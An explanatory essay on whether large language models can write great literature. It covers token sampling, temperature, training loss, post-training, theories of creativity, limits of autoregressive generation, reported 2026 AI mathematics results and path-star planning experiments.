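# Can a large language model write great literature? What next-token prediction explains about creative quality, and what it does not

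## How a language model writes, and what would count as great literature

A large language model is a computer system that writes by predicting text. It estimates how probable each possible next word is given the words so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both work this way, and people now use such systems to write stories, poems and whole novels. Critics, novelists and researchers disagree about whether anything written this way could be great literature. The popular argument against it is that a machine that picks likely words will write likely sentences, which are not what makes up great books.

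The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) made a widely read version of the argument in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. He argues that art results from making a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while a person who types a hundred-word prompt (the instruction to the model) has made about a hundred. The model has to make the rest, either by averaging what other writers have chosen, which Chiang equates with "the least interesting choices possible", or by mimicking one writer, which produces derivative work. People in publishing often reach the same verdict from experience. Nathan Bransford (2026), in *If you think AI can write your book*, describes agents and literary journals swamped with machine-written submissions. He grants that AI can come up with interesting ideas but says it is not good at writing a book.

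Others have been more impressed by AI writing. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a 1,172-word story about AI and grief by an unreleased model, and wrote that no AI writing had "really struck" him before. According to Every's *OpenAI Says Its LLM Can Write Creatively* (2025), the story deeply moved some readers, while others dismissed it as trash. *LLMs and Literature*, an essay by a published writer, argues that the charge of averageness holds for generic prompts but not for specific ones. All of these positions depend on assumptions about how a language model works.

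### One sentence, token by token

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the start of a Douglas Adams title, "So long and thanks for", as an example. Software first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Most English tokens are roughly whole words, so this phrase becomes five tokens. German words are split into more pieces. A twelve-word title by Einstein becomes 27 tokens, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia).

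The tokens then pass through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units with adjustable numerical settings called weights. The network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With a vocabulary cut down to four words for illustration, *all* gets 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws *all*, it appends the word and runs the network again on the longer phrase, and *the* now has a probability of 0.77. Everything the model has already written becomes part of the context for its next word.

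A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If u is a token's score and τ the temperature, the token's probability is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. A low τ widens the gaps between scores and so favours the likely tokens, while a high τ flattens them. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the textbook, works out the effect on the four candidates:

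| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

It is therefore only roughly right to say that a language model picks likely words. A program that always took the single most likely token would write generic and often repetitive text, as the chapter notes, so developers avoid this method. Drawing from the whole list of tokens produces weird sentences, because the odd words at the bottom are each improbable but so numerous that together they come up often. Practical systems use methods between these two extremes.

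### What the training rewards

The probabilities come from training, and training needs a measure of how wrong a guess was. That measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token. With logarithms to base 2, which count in bits, *all* at 0.44 has a surprisal of about 1.2 bits and *that* at 0.08 about 3.6. A word the model was certain of would score zero. The training loss is the average surprisal over a passage of T tokens:

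loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over every token in the passage, of log p(that token, given the true tokens before it)

Training a model on next-token prediction means adjusting its weights to reduce its prediction error over billions of tokens or more of existing text. After each prediction, the training procedure supplies the actual token from the text, whatever the model had favoured, and moves on to the next position, a method called teacher forcing.

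Surprisal also helps predict how quickly people read. Psychologists used to measure how predictable a word was by asking volunteers to fill in a blank. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) found that probabilities from language models generally predict reading times better than the volunteers' answers do. But surprisal doesn't measure literary merit, since a misprint also has high surprisal.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, even when the user wants an answer. When OpenAI's researchers asked an early model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which would be a reasonable next item in a list of exercises.

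Post-training, which covers all the later training, turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into stages. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of requests and good responses. Preference training then uses human or machine judgements about which of two responses is better. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) describes a common version, in which developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's rankings. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. The last stage rewards responses that a program can check, such as answers to mathematics problems. A program can also check whether a story has the requested length, but there is no answer key for literary quality.

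Unlike next-token prediction, preference training and training with checkable rewards grade a whole response and do not require an existing text for the model to match. They can also change how varied the output is. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a model's outputs narrow to a few typical ones.

The systems that people use today have been through a great deal of this. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, including synthetic text from the company's earlier models, as well as examples of professional work commissioned from experienced practitioners. The same disclosures apply to later releases in the model's line. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions changes at every point from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of responses during reinforcement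 learning, the trial-and-reward method behind the later stages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, the technical report published with the model, says that its training mix also includes synthetic data. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes how these systems emit text and how their training began, but it leaves out much of what developers trained them to do afterwards.

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen body of text, such as the books of one author. Instruction tuning is a special case of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may write quite differently from the assistant most people know, so anyone reporting a result about "AI writing" needs to specify which kind of model wrote the text.

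### Creativity as novelty with value

People who argue over whether a machine can be creative often disagree about what "creative" means. In this report, creativity means novelty together with value. This excludes a random string of letters, which has no value, and a retyped copy of *Middlemarch*, which isn't new. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist whose account most research on this subject uses, adds that a creative product must be surprising.

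Boden distinguishes an idea that is new to the person who has it from one that is new in human history. Franceschelli and Musolesi add novelty for the beholder: a text can seem new to its reader even if it is not new to its maker or its field. This complicates every experiment in which people rate stories, because someone who has read few stories will find more of them original. Studies therefore distinguish expert readers, who have professional or graduate training in writing, from lay readers without it.

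Boden also sorts creativity into three kinds, in definitions that *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes. The literary examples here are not hers.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In "A Valediction: Forbidding Mourning", John Donne compares two parted lovers to the legs of a pair of compasses. His readers knew both well but had little reason to connect them.

Exploratory creativity means working within an existing style to find out what it allows and where its limits are. In *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, Agatha Christie kept the country-house murder, the clues and the detective's final explanation, but made the narrator the murderer. Some readers thought this was cheating, which suggests that she had come close to the limits of the form.

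Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define a style. Walt Whitman dropped regular metre and rhyme in *Leaves of Grass*, and after him fewer poets thought verse needed them.

The boundaries between these kinds of creativity are soft, and Christie could arguably be classed differently, but the scheme helps make claims about machines precise. Franceschelli and Musolesi judged that language models might at most manage the combinational and exploratory kinds, and that the training methods of the time could not produce the transformational kind. They were writing about models of GPT-4's generation, which is now several generations old.

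*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) directly tests the ability to combine ideas. In a version since extended to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, it gave 35 models random pairs of things with no known relationship, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and asked for an association, an analogy or a blend between them. The models did 10 to 16 percentage points worse on blends than on the other two. Seventy-five people tried the same tasks and scored below nearly every model on each. So the ability merely to connect remote ideas no longer plausibly separates people from machines. But the task required only a valid link, and Donne's compasses do more than link two things. The fixed foot leans after the moving one and straightens when it comes home, and the poem's consolation depends on that movement.

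### What people mean by "great"

A text can be creative without being great. Critics have never agreed on a definition of greatness, but the word usually means some mixture of craft, originality, depth and lasting reputation.

Craft is control of the medium at every scale. Chiang doubts that an effective thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another of the same meaning, even though the plot would stay the same. Craft is also the easiest quality to test on short passages, because a trained reader can see much of it in a page.

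A great work is original in the sense that nothing like it came before, and readers usually look for that originality in its voice as well as its ideas. In *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, written for the Booker Prize's website in the days of GPT-4, Ian Leslie observes that we value literary novelists both for surprising us and for being consistent. He recognizes that consistency also makes them easier to imitate, because a consistent voice is a pattern and language models learn patterns. A model trained on all of Kazuo Ishiguro's novels might well pick up the cool, plain style and the narrator who cannot quite say what happened. Leslie replies that the result would be "Ishiguro-ish", because these models draw on past writing and an imitation loses something of its source.

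A story is deep if it still holds our interest on rereading. Leslie separates puzzles, which the right piece of information solves, from mysteries, which more information only deepens. A detective story ends when we learn who did it, but readers of *The Great Gatsby* are still discussing the green light because nothing in the book settles what it meant to Gatsby. Leslie believes that language models can only supply answers. Rereading machine-written texts could prove this prediction wrong, but a quick rating exercise could not, because a vague story and a deep one may look alike on first reading.

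A work's lasting reputation depends on other people. Franceschelli and Musolesi, following the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, describe a cycle in which writers draw on existing literature, critics, other artists and the public decide which new works to promote and preserve, and those works change the literature that later writers inherit. This process is slow, and people sometimes misjudge new works. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in 1851, and its reputation as a great American novel dates largely from the 1920s. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and no work by a model of this kind has existed long enough for anyone to say whether people will keep reading it. We can't find out sooner by experiment. For now, we can gather evidence about a work's craft and originality and, with patient readers, its depth.

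### The text and its author

Leslie opens his essay at an imagined Booker ceremony in 2040, where the novelist Sally Rooney announces that the machine has won. He later supposes that someone submitted the novel under a pseudonym and that its origin came out only at the last minute. By then the judges have compared the book with its rivals and decided it is the best. Many people in the room would still object, and rereading the book would not resolve their objections.

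How good a text can be is a separate question from whether a text without a human author can count as literature. One reader may find a machine's poem flawless but deny that it is literature. Another may have no objection in principle to machine-made literature but think that all of it so far is poor.

Chiang's essay makes both sorts of argument. His claim about average choices concerns the words on the page. His claim that language requires an intention to communicate, which a model lacks, would apply to a perfect page as much as to a bland one. He points out that "I'm sorry" is statistically unremarkable, but a sincere apology is still valuable because of the person who offers it. Tony Tulathimutte (2016), in *Proposals Toward the End of Writing*, had already asked what would become of our relationship to literature with an author "who was never alive to begin with". He presents the case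 for preferring human books, which is that literature is communication and needs a consciousness behind it, and then begins to question it. *LLMs and Literature* argues, against Chiang, that literary value depends much less on the author's intention than critics assume.

The two questions also call for different evidence. Quality can be tested with a blind comparison, in which readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them. Because the comparison hides the author, its results can't show whether the author matters. People who care about origin need other evidence, such as a writer's word or the output of an AI detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Origin already matters in the book trade. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, Katie Dancey-Downs describes publishers cutting ties with authors accused of using AI while a French prize sets out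 to celebrate machine-made novels. The objection in her title doesn't depend on how good those novels are.

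## What next-token prediction does and does not rule out

Simple mathematics can help check Chiang's complaint about average choices. In principle, a program that chooses each word by its probability can produce text far from the average of everything it has read, though next-token prediction does have several limits.

### The chain rule

Take a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, where the last token marks the end. According to the chain rule of probability,

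P(whole text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) × … × P(x_T given all the earlier tokens)

This holds for every probability distribution over texts. The probability of a token given the earlier ones is the probability of the opening with that token divided by the probability of the opening without it. If 2% of the texts in some collection open with "It was" and 1% open with "It was the", then *the* has a probability of 0.5 after "It was". When we multiply these fractions together, the top of each cancels the bottom of the next, leaving only the probability of the whole text.

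Suppose a machine picks at random from 1,000 great novels that nobody has written yet. A next-token predictor could do the same job. It would draw the first token with probabilities that match the share of the novels beginning with each token, set aside the novels that begin differently, and repeat the process for the next token with those that remain. After a sentence or two, only one novel would still fit, and every later token would have a probability of 1. The predictor would produce a great novel every time, even though it writes one token at a time.

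*On the Creativity of AI Agents* uses this product of probabilities to define an autoregressive language model, meaning one that bases each token on the ones before it. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) traces the idea that such a model could capture language to papers that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948 and 1951. But the chain rule doesn't supply the probabilities. A real model has to estimate them from existing text and compute each one in a reasonable time, and its real limits come from these two requirements.

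### The average of all texts

*LLMs and Literature* quotes a critic who thinks ChatGPT works out what an average essay on *Macbeth* would look like and then adjusts it to the request, so that the result is "always a reflection of the mean". The historian Dan Cohen (2023) made a more technical version of this argument in *Can Engineered Writing Ever Be Great?*, writing that without some intervention, a model will select the most common next word, which is "a recipe for unvaried familiarity".

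These arguments treat the most likely text as if it were typical. Suppose a story has 100 points where either a common word or an unusual one would do. At each point, the writer independently chooses the common word with 90% probability. Suppose a model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

The most likely single text uses the common word at all 100 points. Its probability is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so a model that samples faithfully will write it about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sample has about ten unusual words, as the writer's own stories do, and nearly all samples have between four and sixteen. Any particular text with ten unusual words is 3.5 billion times less likely than the text with none, but there are 17 trillion such texts, so the model is far more likely to write one of them.

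A lower temperature increases the odds in favour of the common word. At τ = 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1.

| Temperature | Chance of an unusual word at each point | Average number in the text | Chance that the text has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 4 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 1 | 29% |
| close to 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

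In a comment under *LLMs and Literature*, one reader says that people typically run models at a temperature of 0.7 or less. They often also use top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens at each step. According to the reader, a base model already does rare things rarely, and these settings then remove them. The reader blames much of this on post-training, which may have pushed the model towards safe choices before anyone sets the temperature.

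The word "average" is also misleading, because the average of two probability distributions is a mixture, not a compromise. Suppose a model has read equal amounts of Ernest Hemingway and Henry James. It won't necessarily write sentences of medium length, because its first words can lead it to continue in one author's style. If the first ten words it draws are each twice as likely from James as from Hemingway, the odds that this is a James text rise from even to more than 1,000 to 1, and from then on the model's probabilities are almost entirely those of James. If those words had favored Hemingway as strongly, the model would have continued in his style instead.

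A prompt narrows the mixture in the same way. Thousands of existing essays fit a request for an essay on the themes of *Macbeth*, and the reply will resemble them. *LLMs and Literature* tries a prompt with fewer precedents, asking for the opening of a story about a sentient vacuum cleaner in the manner of Thomas Pynchon, Harlan Ellison and H. P. Lovecraft. The machine's first thought is "coiling awake like a pale worm disturbed in its cosmic soil". The essay's author concedes that readers may think the result terrible, but it is hardly an average of existing prose. The commenter objects that a clever prompt can make a model interesting only for a passage perhaps a few times as long as the prompt, after which a reader who knows the three writers will see only a bland pastiche. The author replies that rounds of criticism and revision could keep the writing interesting for longer, but neither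 of them offers measurements.

Cohen has a better objection than the one about common words. He points out that a higher temperature makes a model's choices more random but not necessarily better, whereas a good writer departs from the expected for a reason, such as to jolt the reader after a stretch of plain prose. In the example above the 100 choices were independent, but in a poem they depend on each other. Once Donne has compared the lovers to a pair of compasses, words such as *foot* and *lean*, which would be odd in most love poems, become natural. A model that predicted Donne well would have to give those words a higher probability there than in other love poems. So a model could in principle learn purposeful surprise from next-token prediction. Experiments are needed to show whether existing models have learned it, and researchers have begun to compare the surprisal of human and machine-written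 fiction.

### Great books in the training loss

The training loss has no term for quality. If a model initially gives a cookie notice and a line of Emily Dickinson the same probability, raising either probability by the same amount lowers the loss equally.

Great books are a tiny part of a model's training data. Suppose they supply 0.01% of the training tokens, and some change to the model improves its predictions of them by one nat (about 1.44 bits) per token, so that it typically gives the right token about 2.7 times the probability it did before. This would be an enormous improvement in how well it models great prose, but the average loss over the whole training set would fall by only 0.0001 nats. Improving predictions of everything else by about 0.0001 nats per token would lower the average loss just as much, and that could come from slightly better accuracy on dates and commas.

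Training therefore puts very little pressure on a model to capture the finest distinctions in literary prose. But a model can still learn from great books. At 0.01% of the training text, they would amount to at least a billion tokens for a model trained on as much text as GPT-6 Astra, enough for several thousand novels. Developers can also fine-tune a model on great books alone, and then the same improvement lowers the loss by one nat.

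Even a perfect predictor would not necessarily write well. It would predict bad writing as accurately as good writing, so the prompt or later training would have to steer it towards the latter. A good predictor may also be a poor planner. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes this point about language models, citing a finding that they already predict the next token of web text better than people do.

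### Errors over the length of a novel

In talks in 2023, the neural network researcher Yann LeCun popularized the argument that errors accumulate as a language model writes, so a long text such as a novel is more likely to go wrong than a short one. Let e be the probability that a new token takes the text outside the set of acceptable continuations. If every token carries the same independent risk, and no later token can correct an error, a text of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

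A fairly short novel has about 100,000 tokens. If a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens on average, the chance that the novel stays acceptable to the end is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. At one error per 100,000 tokens, the chance is 37%. For a 90% chance, the model could make only about one error per million tokens.

The way models learn makes the worry more plausible. In training with teacher forcing, a model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, but when it writes on its own, it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. According to *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021), a major weakness of autoregressive models is that one-step-ahead loss is often a poor measure of error over many steps. The paper adds that the first few steps matter a great deal because they constrain all the text that follows.

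But LeCun's formula depends on two unrealistic assumptions. The risk of error varies greatly from token to token. A model writing a story set in 1910 may get wrong whether the hero would own a telephone, but it will have no trouble completing the word "telephone". Errors cluster at a limited number of hard decisions, and a system can put extra effort into those.

Later text can also repair an error. Suppose the model goes off course at one token in 1,000, and at every token after that has a 5% chance of recovering. The share of the text that is off course then settles at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, whether the text has ten thousand tokens or ten million. A novel of 100,000 tokens would have about a hundred bad patches, averaging about 20 tokens each. It would need editing, as most manuscripts do, but its length would not make failure inevitable.

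Some errors are easier to fix in fiction than in most other writing. If a character gives her age as thirty in one chapter and thirty-four in another, the author can decide that she lied. A system that drafts, rereads and revises isn't tied to its first attempt in any case. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* warns against confusing the complaint that a model cannot go back and change what it has written with the complaint that training on next tokens can fail to teach a model to plan at all. Experiments on small artificial tasks support the second complaint.

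LeCun's argument is still partly right. A model has to detect a mistake before it can repair it. A character who dies twice is easy to detect, but a dull chapter may contain nothing that looks like a mistake, and rereading it won't help unless the model can recognize that it is dull.

### Texts that are hard to write from left to right

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but not that anyone can compute them quickly. For example, a text might consist of a number followed by its two prime factors, such as "2021 = 43 × 47". A writer can produce such texts easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that must work from left to right has to write the product first and then find its factors. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

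Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2020) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that a standard autoregressive model can't match some distributions, because it does a limited amount of computation for each token. That amount can grow with the length of the text, but no faster than some fixed power of it, so the model can't match a distribution whose next-token probabilities take longer than that to compute. Extra training data and longer training don't help. A model of the standard design can escape the limit only if its size grows faster than any fixed power of the text's length, and Lin and colleagues conclude that simply training larger models is not a complete solution.

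A detective story is somewhat like the factoring problem. Its author often chooses the culprit before writing page one and works backwards to the clues, while the reader has to work forwards from them. An author who started without a solution would have to find one that fitted all the clues she had already written.

A model can solve both problems by first putting the primes, or the name of the murderer, into notes that the reader never sees, and then writing the text with the notes in its context. Lin and colleagues list a design of this type, in which the model settles hidden variables before the text, among the alternatives that escape their limit. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) acknowledges that enough written intermediate steps expand what a token-by-token model can do, although it favours a different kind of model for planning. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023)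 kept the usual order of writing but let the model sketch possible continuations and consult them before choosing each token. On several tasks, this did better than ordinary models with more weights.

Nobody has shown that the theorem rules out great novels. Human novelists also have limited computing power, and they compensate with notebooks, outlines and drafts, which are much the same remedy.

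### The imitation ceiling

Another worry is that an imitator can never be better than the people it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves one version of this. In its setting, several experts respond to the same situations, and a score measures the quality of each response. A perfect learner copies the experts' combined probabilities. If it samples from these probabilities unchanged, at a temperature of 1, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

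A low temperature can let a model outperform the people it imitates. Suppose that in some chess position each player in the training data finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each with a probability of 10%. A model that imitates them faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays that move because it is the most likely. This works like a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because their errors are split among the six bad ones.

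Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small models on the transcripts using next-token prediction, without giving them the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two both played at a rating of around 1500. Much of their improvement came from a small share of positions, presumably the ones where ordinary players blunder. The third model did no better than the players it learned from, which the researchers attribute to less variation between players' moves in its training games.

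The researchers write that the model removes errors, and that this is no evidence that it can find novel solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

This kind of vote may work poorly for fiction. Suppose ten writers need an adjective for moonlight. Each writes "silver" 30% of the time and otherwise uses one word that none of the others would think of. When their probabilities are averaged, "silver" gets 30% and each private word gets 7%. At a low temperature the model will write "silver" every time, although every writer usually avoids it. A low temperature raised a model above its teachers in chess, where players tend to agree on good moves and blunder in different ways. Writers often share clichés and differ in their best phrases, so the same setting could make a model's prose worse than its teachers'. It would still help with things good writers agree on, such as spelling and keeping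 track of who is in the room.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the sources it was trained on. Voting is an example of the first, "skill denoising", which removes the sources' errors. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever source is best at the task. In skill generalization, it combines what different sources know to do something that none of them could. In experiments with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped. For literature, selection and generalization look more promising than voting, because a model could take dialogue from one tradition and structure from another without losing what is distinctive about either.

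The proof also covers only imitation, so the ceiling doesn't apply when developers train a model to earn a reward. The quality of the writing then depends on how well the reward measures good writing.

### Is token prediction a dead end for creativity?

Olatunji and Sheppard (2025) argue in *Next Token Prediction Is a Dead End for Creativity* that token prediction is fundamentally misaligned with real creativity because it favours surface coherence over spontaneity, originality and "improvisational risk". Their case study is battle rap, in which performers take turns insulting each other in verse before an audience. They say predictive systems cannot truly engage in adversarial or emotionally resonant exchanges. They prefer to treat creativity as a process of interaction rather than an output.

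Next-token training doesn't imply that a model's writing will be coherent only on the surface. A model that samples faithfully uses unusual words as often as the writers it learned from. It also can't reach a low loss by learning surface patterns alone. To predict the last chapters of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* well, a model that had never seen the book would have to infer who killed Ackroyd. A model that had learned only the style of detective stories would predict them poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related argument that training by prediction shaped the model, but its internal workings need not look like prediction. Its example is a person solving a maths problem, who goes through the steps without feeling that they are predicting anything.

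Interaction isn't an obvious obstacle either. In a rap battle, the opponent's verse becomes part of the model's context, so the model's reply depends on it. An audience could judge the reply without knowing who wrote it. If "truly engage" means that the performer must be able to feel insulted, then the objection is to the performer, and better verses would make no difference.

It is also hard to blame token prediction for what present systems do, because other factors shape their output. Developers usually give an assistant post-training that encourages politeness, which is a handicap in battle rap, and they also choose its sampling settings. To show that token prediction caused a weak performance, Olatunji and Sheppard would need to compare systems that differ in whether they predict tokens and in little else.

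Their point about risk is harder to dismiss. Next-token prediction teaches a model to depart from convention about as often as the writers in its training data did, without favouring the departures that succeed. If a great book needs something that hardly anyone has tried before, a model that only predicts will rarely try it. Some other part of the process, such as a reward, a demanding prompt or selection among many drafts, would have to favour the successful attempts.

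### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Recent work in mathematics has tested how far a token-by-token system can go when it has these other parts. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the news in mid-2025 was still that AI systems could match the world's best high-school students.

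*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the math problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It estimates that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, as much text as 10 to 200 short novels. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). This is evidence against the general claim that a model runs out of originality once its output is a few times as long as its prompt.

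Some of the finished arguments are also very long. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. A proof of that length needs planning, because a lemma near the beginning has to be exactly what a step near the end requires.

On November 20 an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. If every line had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error, LeCun's formula would have put the chance of a correct proof at about 3 in 100 million. But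 Lean rejects faulty steps, and a model can then rewrite them.

The results are original too. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the October results as counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in the model's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Applying the same technique to such different problems is what Boden calls combinational creativity.

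The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing question about how well computers can find approximate solutions, may go beyond that. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones specialists had been using. In November the company's model also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying large grids of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. The proof had to show that no faster method exists. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving this to be much easier than the P versus NP problem.

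So writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from producing long, planned and original work. That doesn't mean a model can write great literature, because mathematics has advantages that fiction lacks. Software can often check whether a proof is valid, which helps in training, lets a model find its errors as it works, and makes failed attempts easy to discard. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. A publisher with 4,000 machine-written novels would have no program to pick out the ones worth reading.

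A proof can also be badly written and still succeed. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It left much unclear, its citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask another model to gather the claims she wanted from across the text. These faults don't make the theorem less true, but they would make a novel bad. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October results, commits the company to improving the citations, exposition and presentation of its papers in future releases.

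## Experiments on small artificial tasks that need a planned surprise

It is hard to measure how often a language model writes an original twist, because readers disagree about what counts as new and nobody can compare a plot with everything in a large model's training data. If the model writes short strings of symbols instead of stories, a program can check whether each string obeys the task's rules and whether it appeared in training. Several research groups have used such tasks to test whether next-token prediction teaches a model to decide on an ending before it writes the beginning.

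### A star-shaped map

Much of this work starts from the path-star task, which Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. The model gets a map on which several arms run outwards from a central point. The map comes as a shuffled list of links, followed by a start and a goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. Suppose the links are

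5→61, 7→3, 12→40, 28→5, 7→28, 3→12

and the model has to get from 7 to 61. The answer is 7, 28, 5, 61. It is easy to find backwards, because only one link leads to each point: 61 comes from 5, 5 from 28, and 28 from 7. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must choose between 3 and 28 at the first step, before it has written any of the points that make 28 the right choice.

Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens during training, makes the rest of the path too easy. When the model has to predict 5, it already has 28 in its context, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 28. It can find 61 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the trick, it learns nothing about planning from the later tokens. Only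 the first choice still requires a plan, and a single right-or-wrong signal does little to help the model discover a procedure with several steps, because getting most of the steps right is no better than getting none right.

The researchers trained models on 200,000 maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. These are the percentages of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019:

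| Arms | Points in the path | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the model did about as well as choosing an arm at random would. When the researchers started it on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

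This flaw arises during learning, unlike the accumulating errors LeCun described, which arise during generation. Given the correct first step, a small model completed paths of 40 points almost perfectly, so errors hardly accumulated. Revision can repair occasional slips, but if the model never learned to plan, a checker can only make it guess again. Guessing again would work on a map with two arms, but it is less likely to work for a novel, which has far more than two possible plots.

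Teacherless training removes the shortcut by replacing the correct earlier tokens with meaningless placeholders. To learn "14 × 14 = 196" this way, a model has to predict the 6 without being given the 1 and the 9. The table shows that this can work well but can also fail abruptly. Small models trained from scratch failed on almost every map. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the method as inconsistent, and *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) describes it as unsuitable for more general kinds of text generation.

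*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) and *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) both reproduced the failure of ordinary training, with accuracy no better than chance. The second paper also tested a branching map on which the lookup trick doesn't work. Models given ordinary next-token training began to learn to plan on this map, although training on several future tokens still worked better. This suggests that the lookup trick causes much of the failure. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary training but inserted a point from further along the path before the answer. The model could then solve longer maps, even when it had to produce that point itself.

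### Spies, shoes and sneakers

The path-star task has one right answer, so it tests planning but not originality. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues designed four tasks with many right answers. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

The experiments start from a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Spies and shoes have little to do with each other, but both are connected to *sneakers*. Whoever makes up the joke has to think of that word first, although the audience hears it last.

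*Sibling discovery* turns this into a task with arbitrary symbols. The standard version has five "parents", which correspond to the punchline, and each has 500 "children". A valid output names two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The model has to learn from examples which children belong to which parent, then produce pairs of siblings that were not in those examples.

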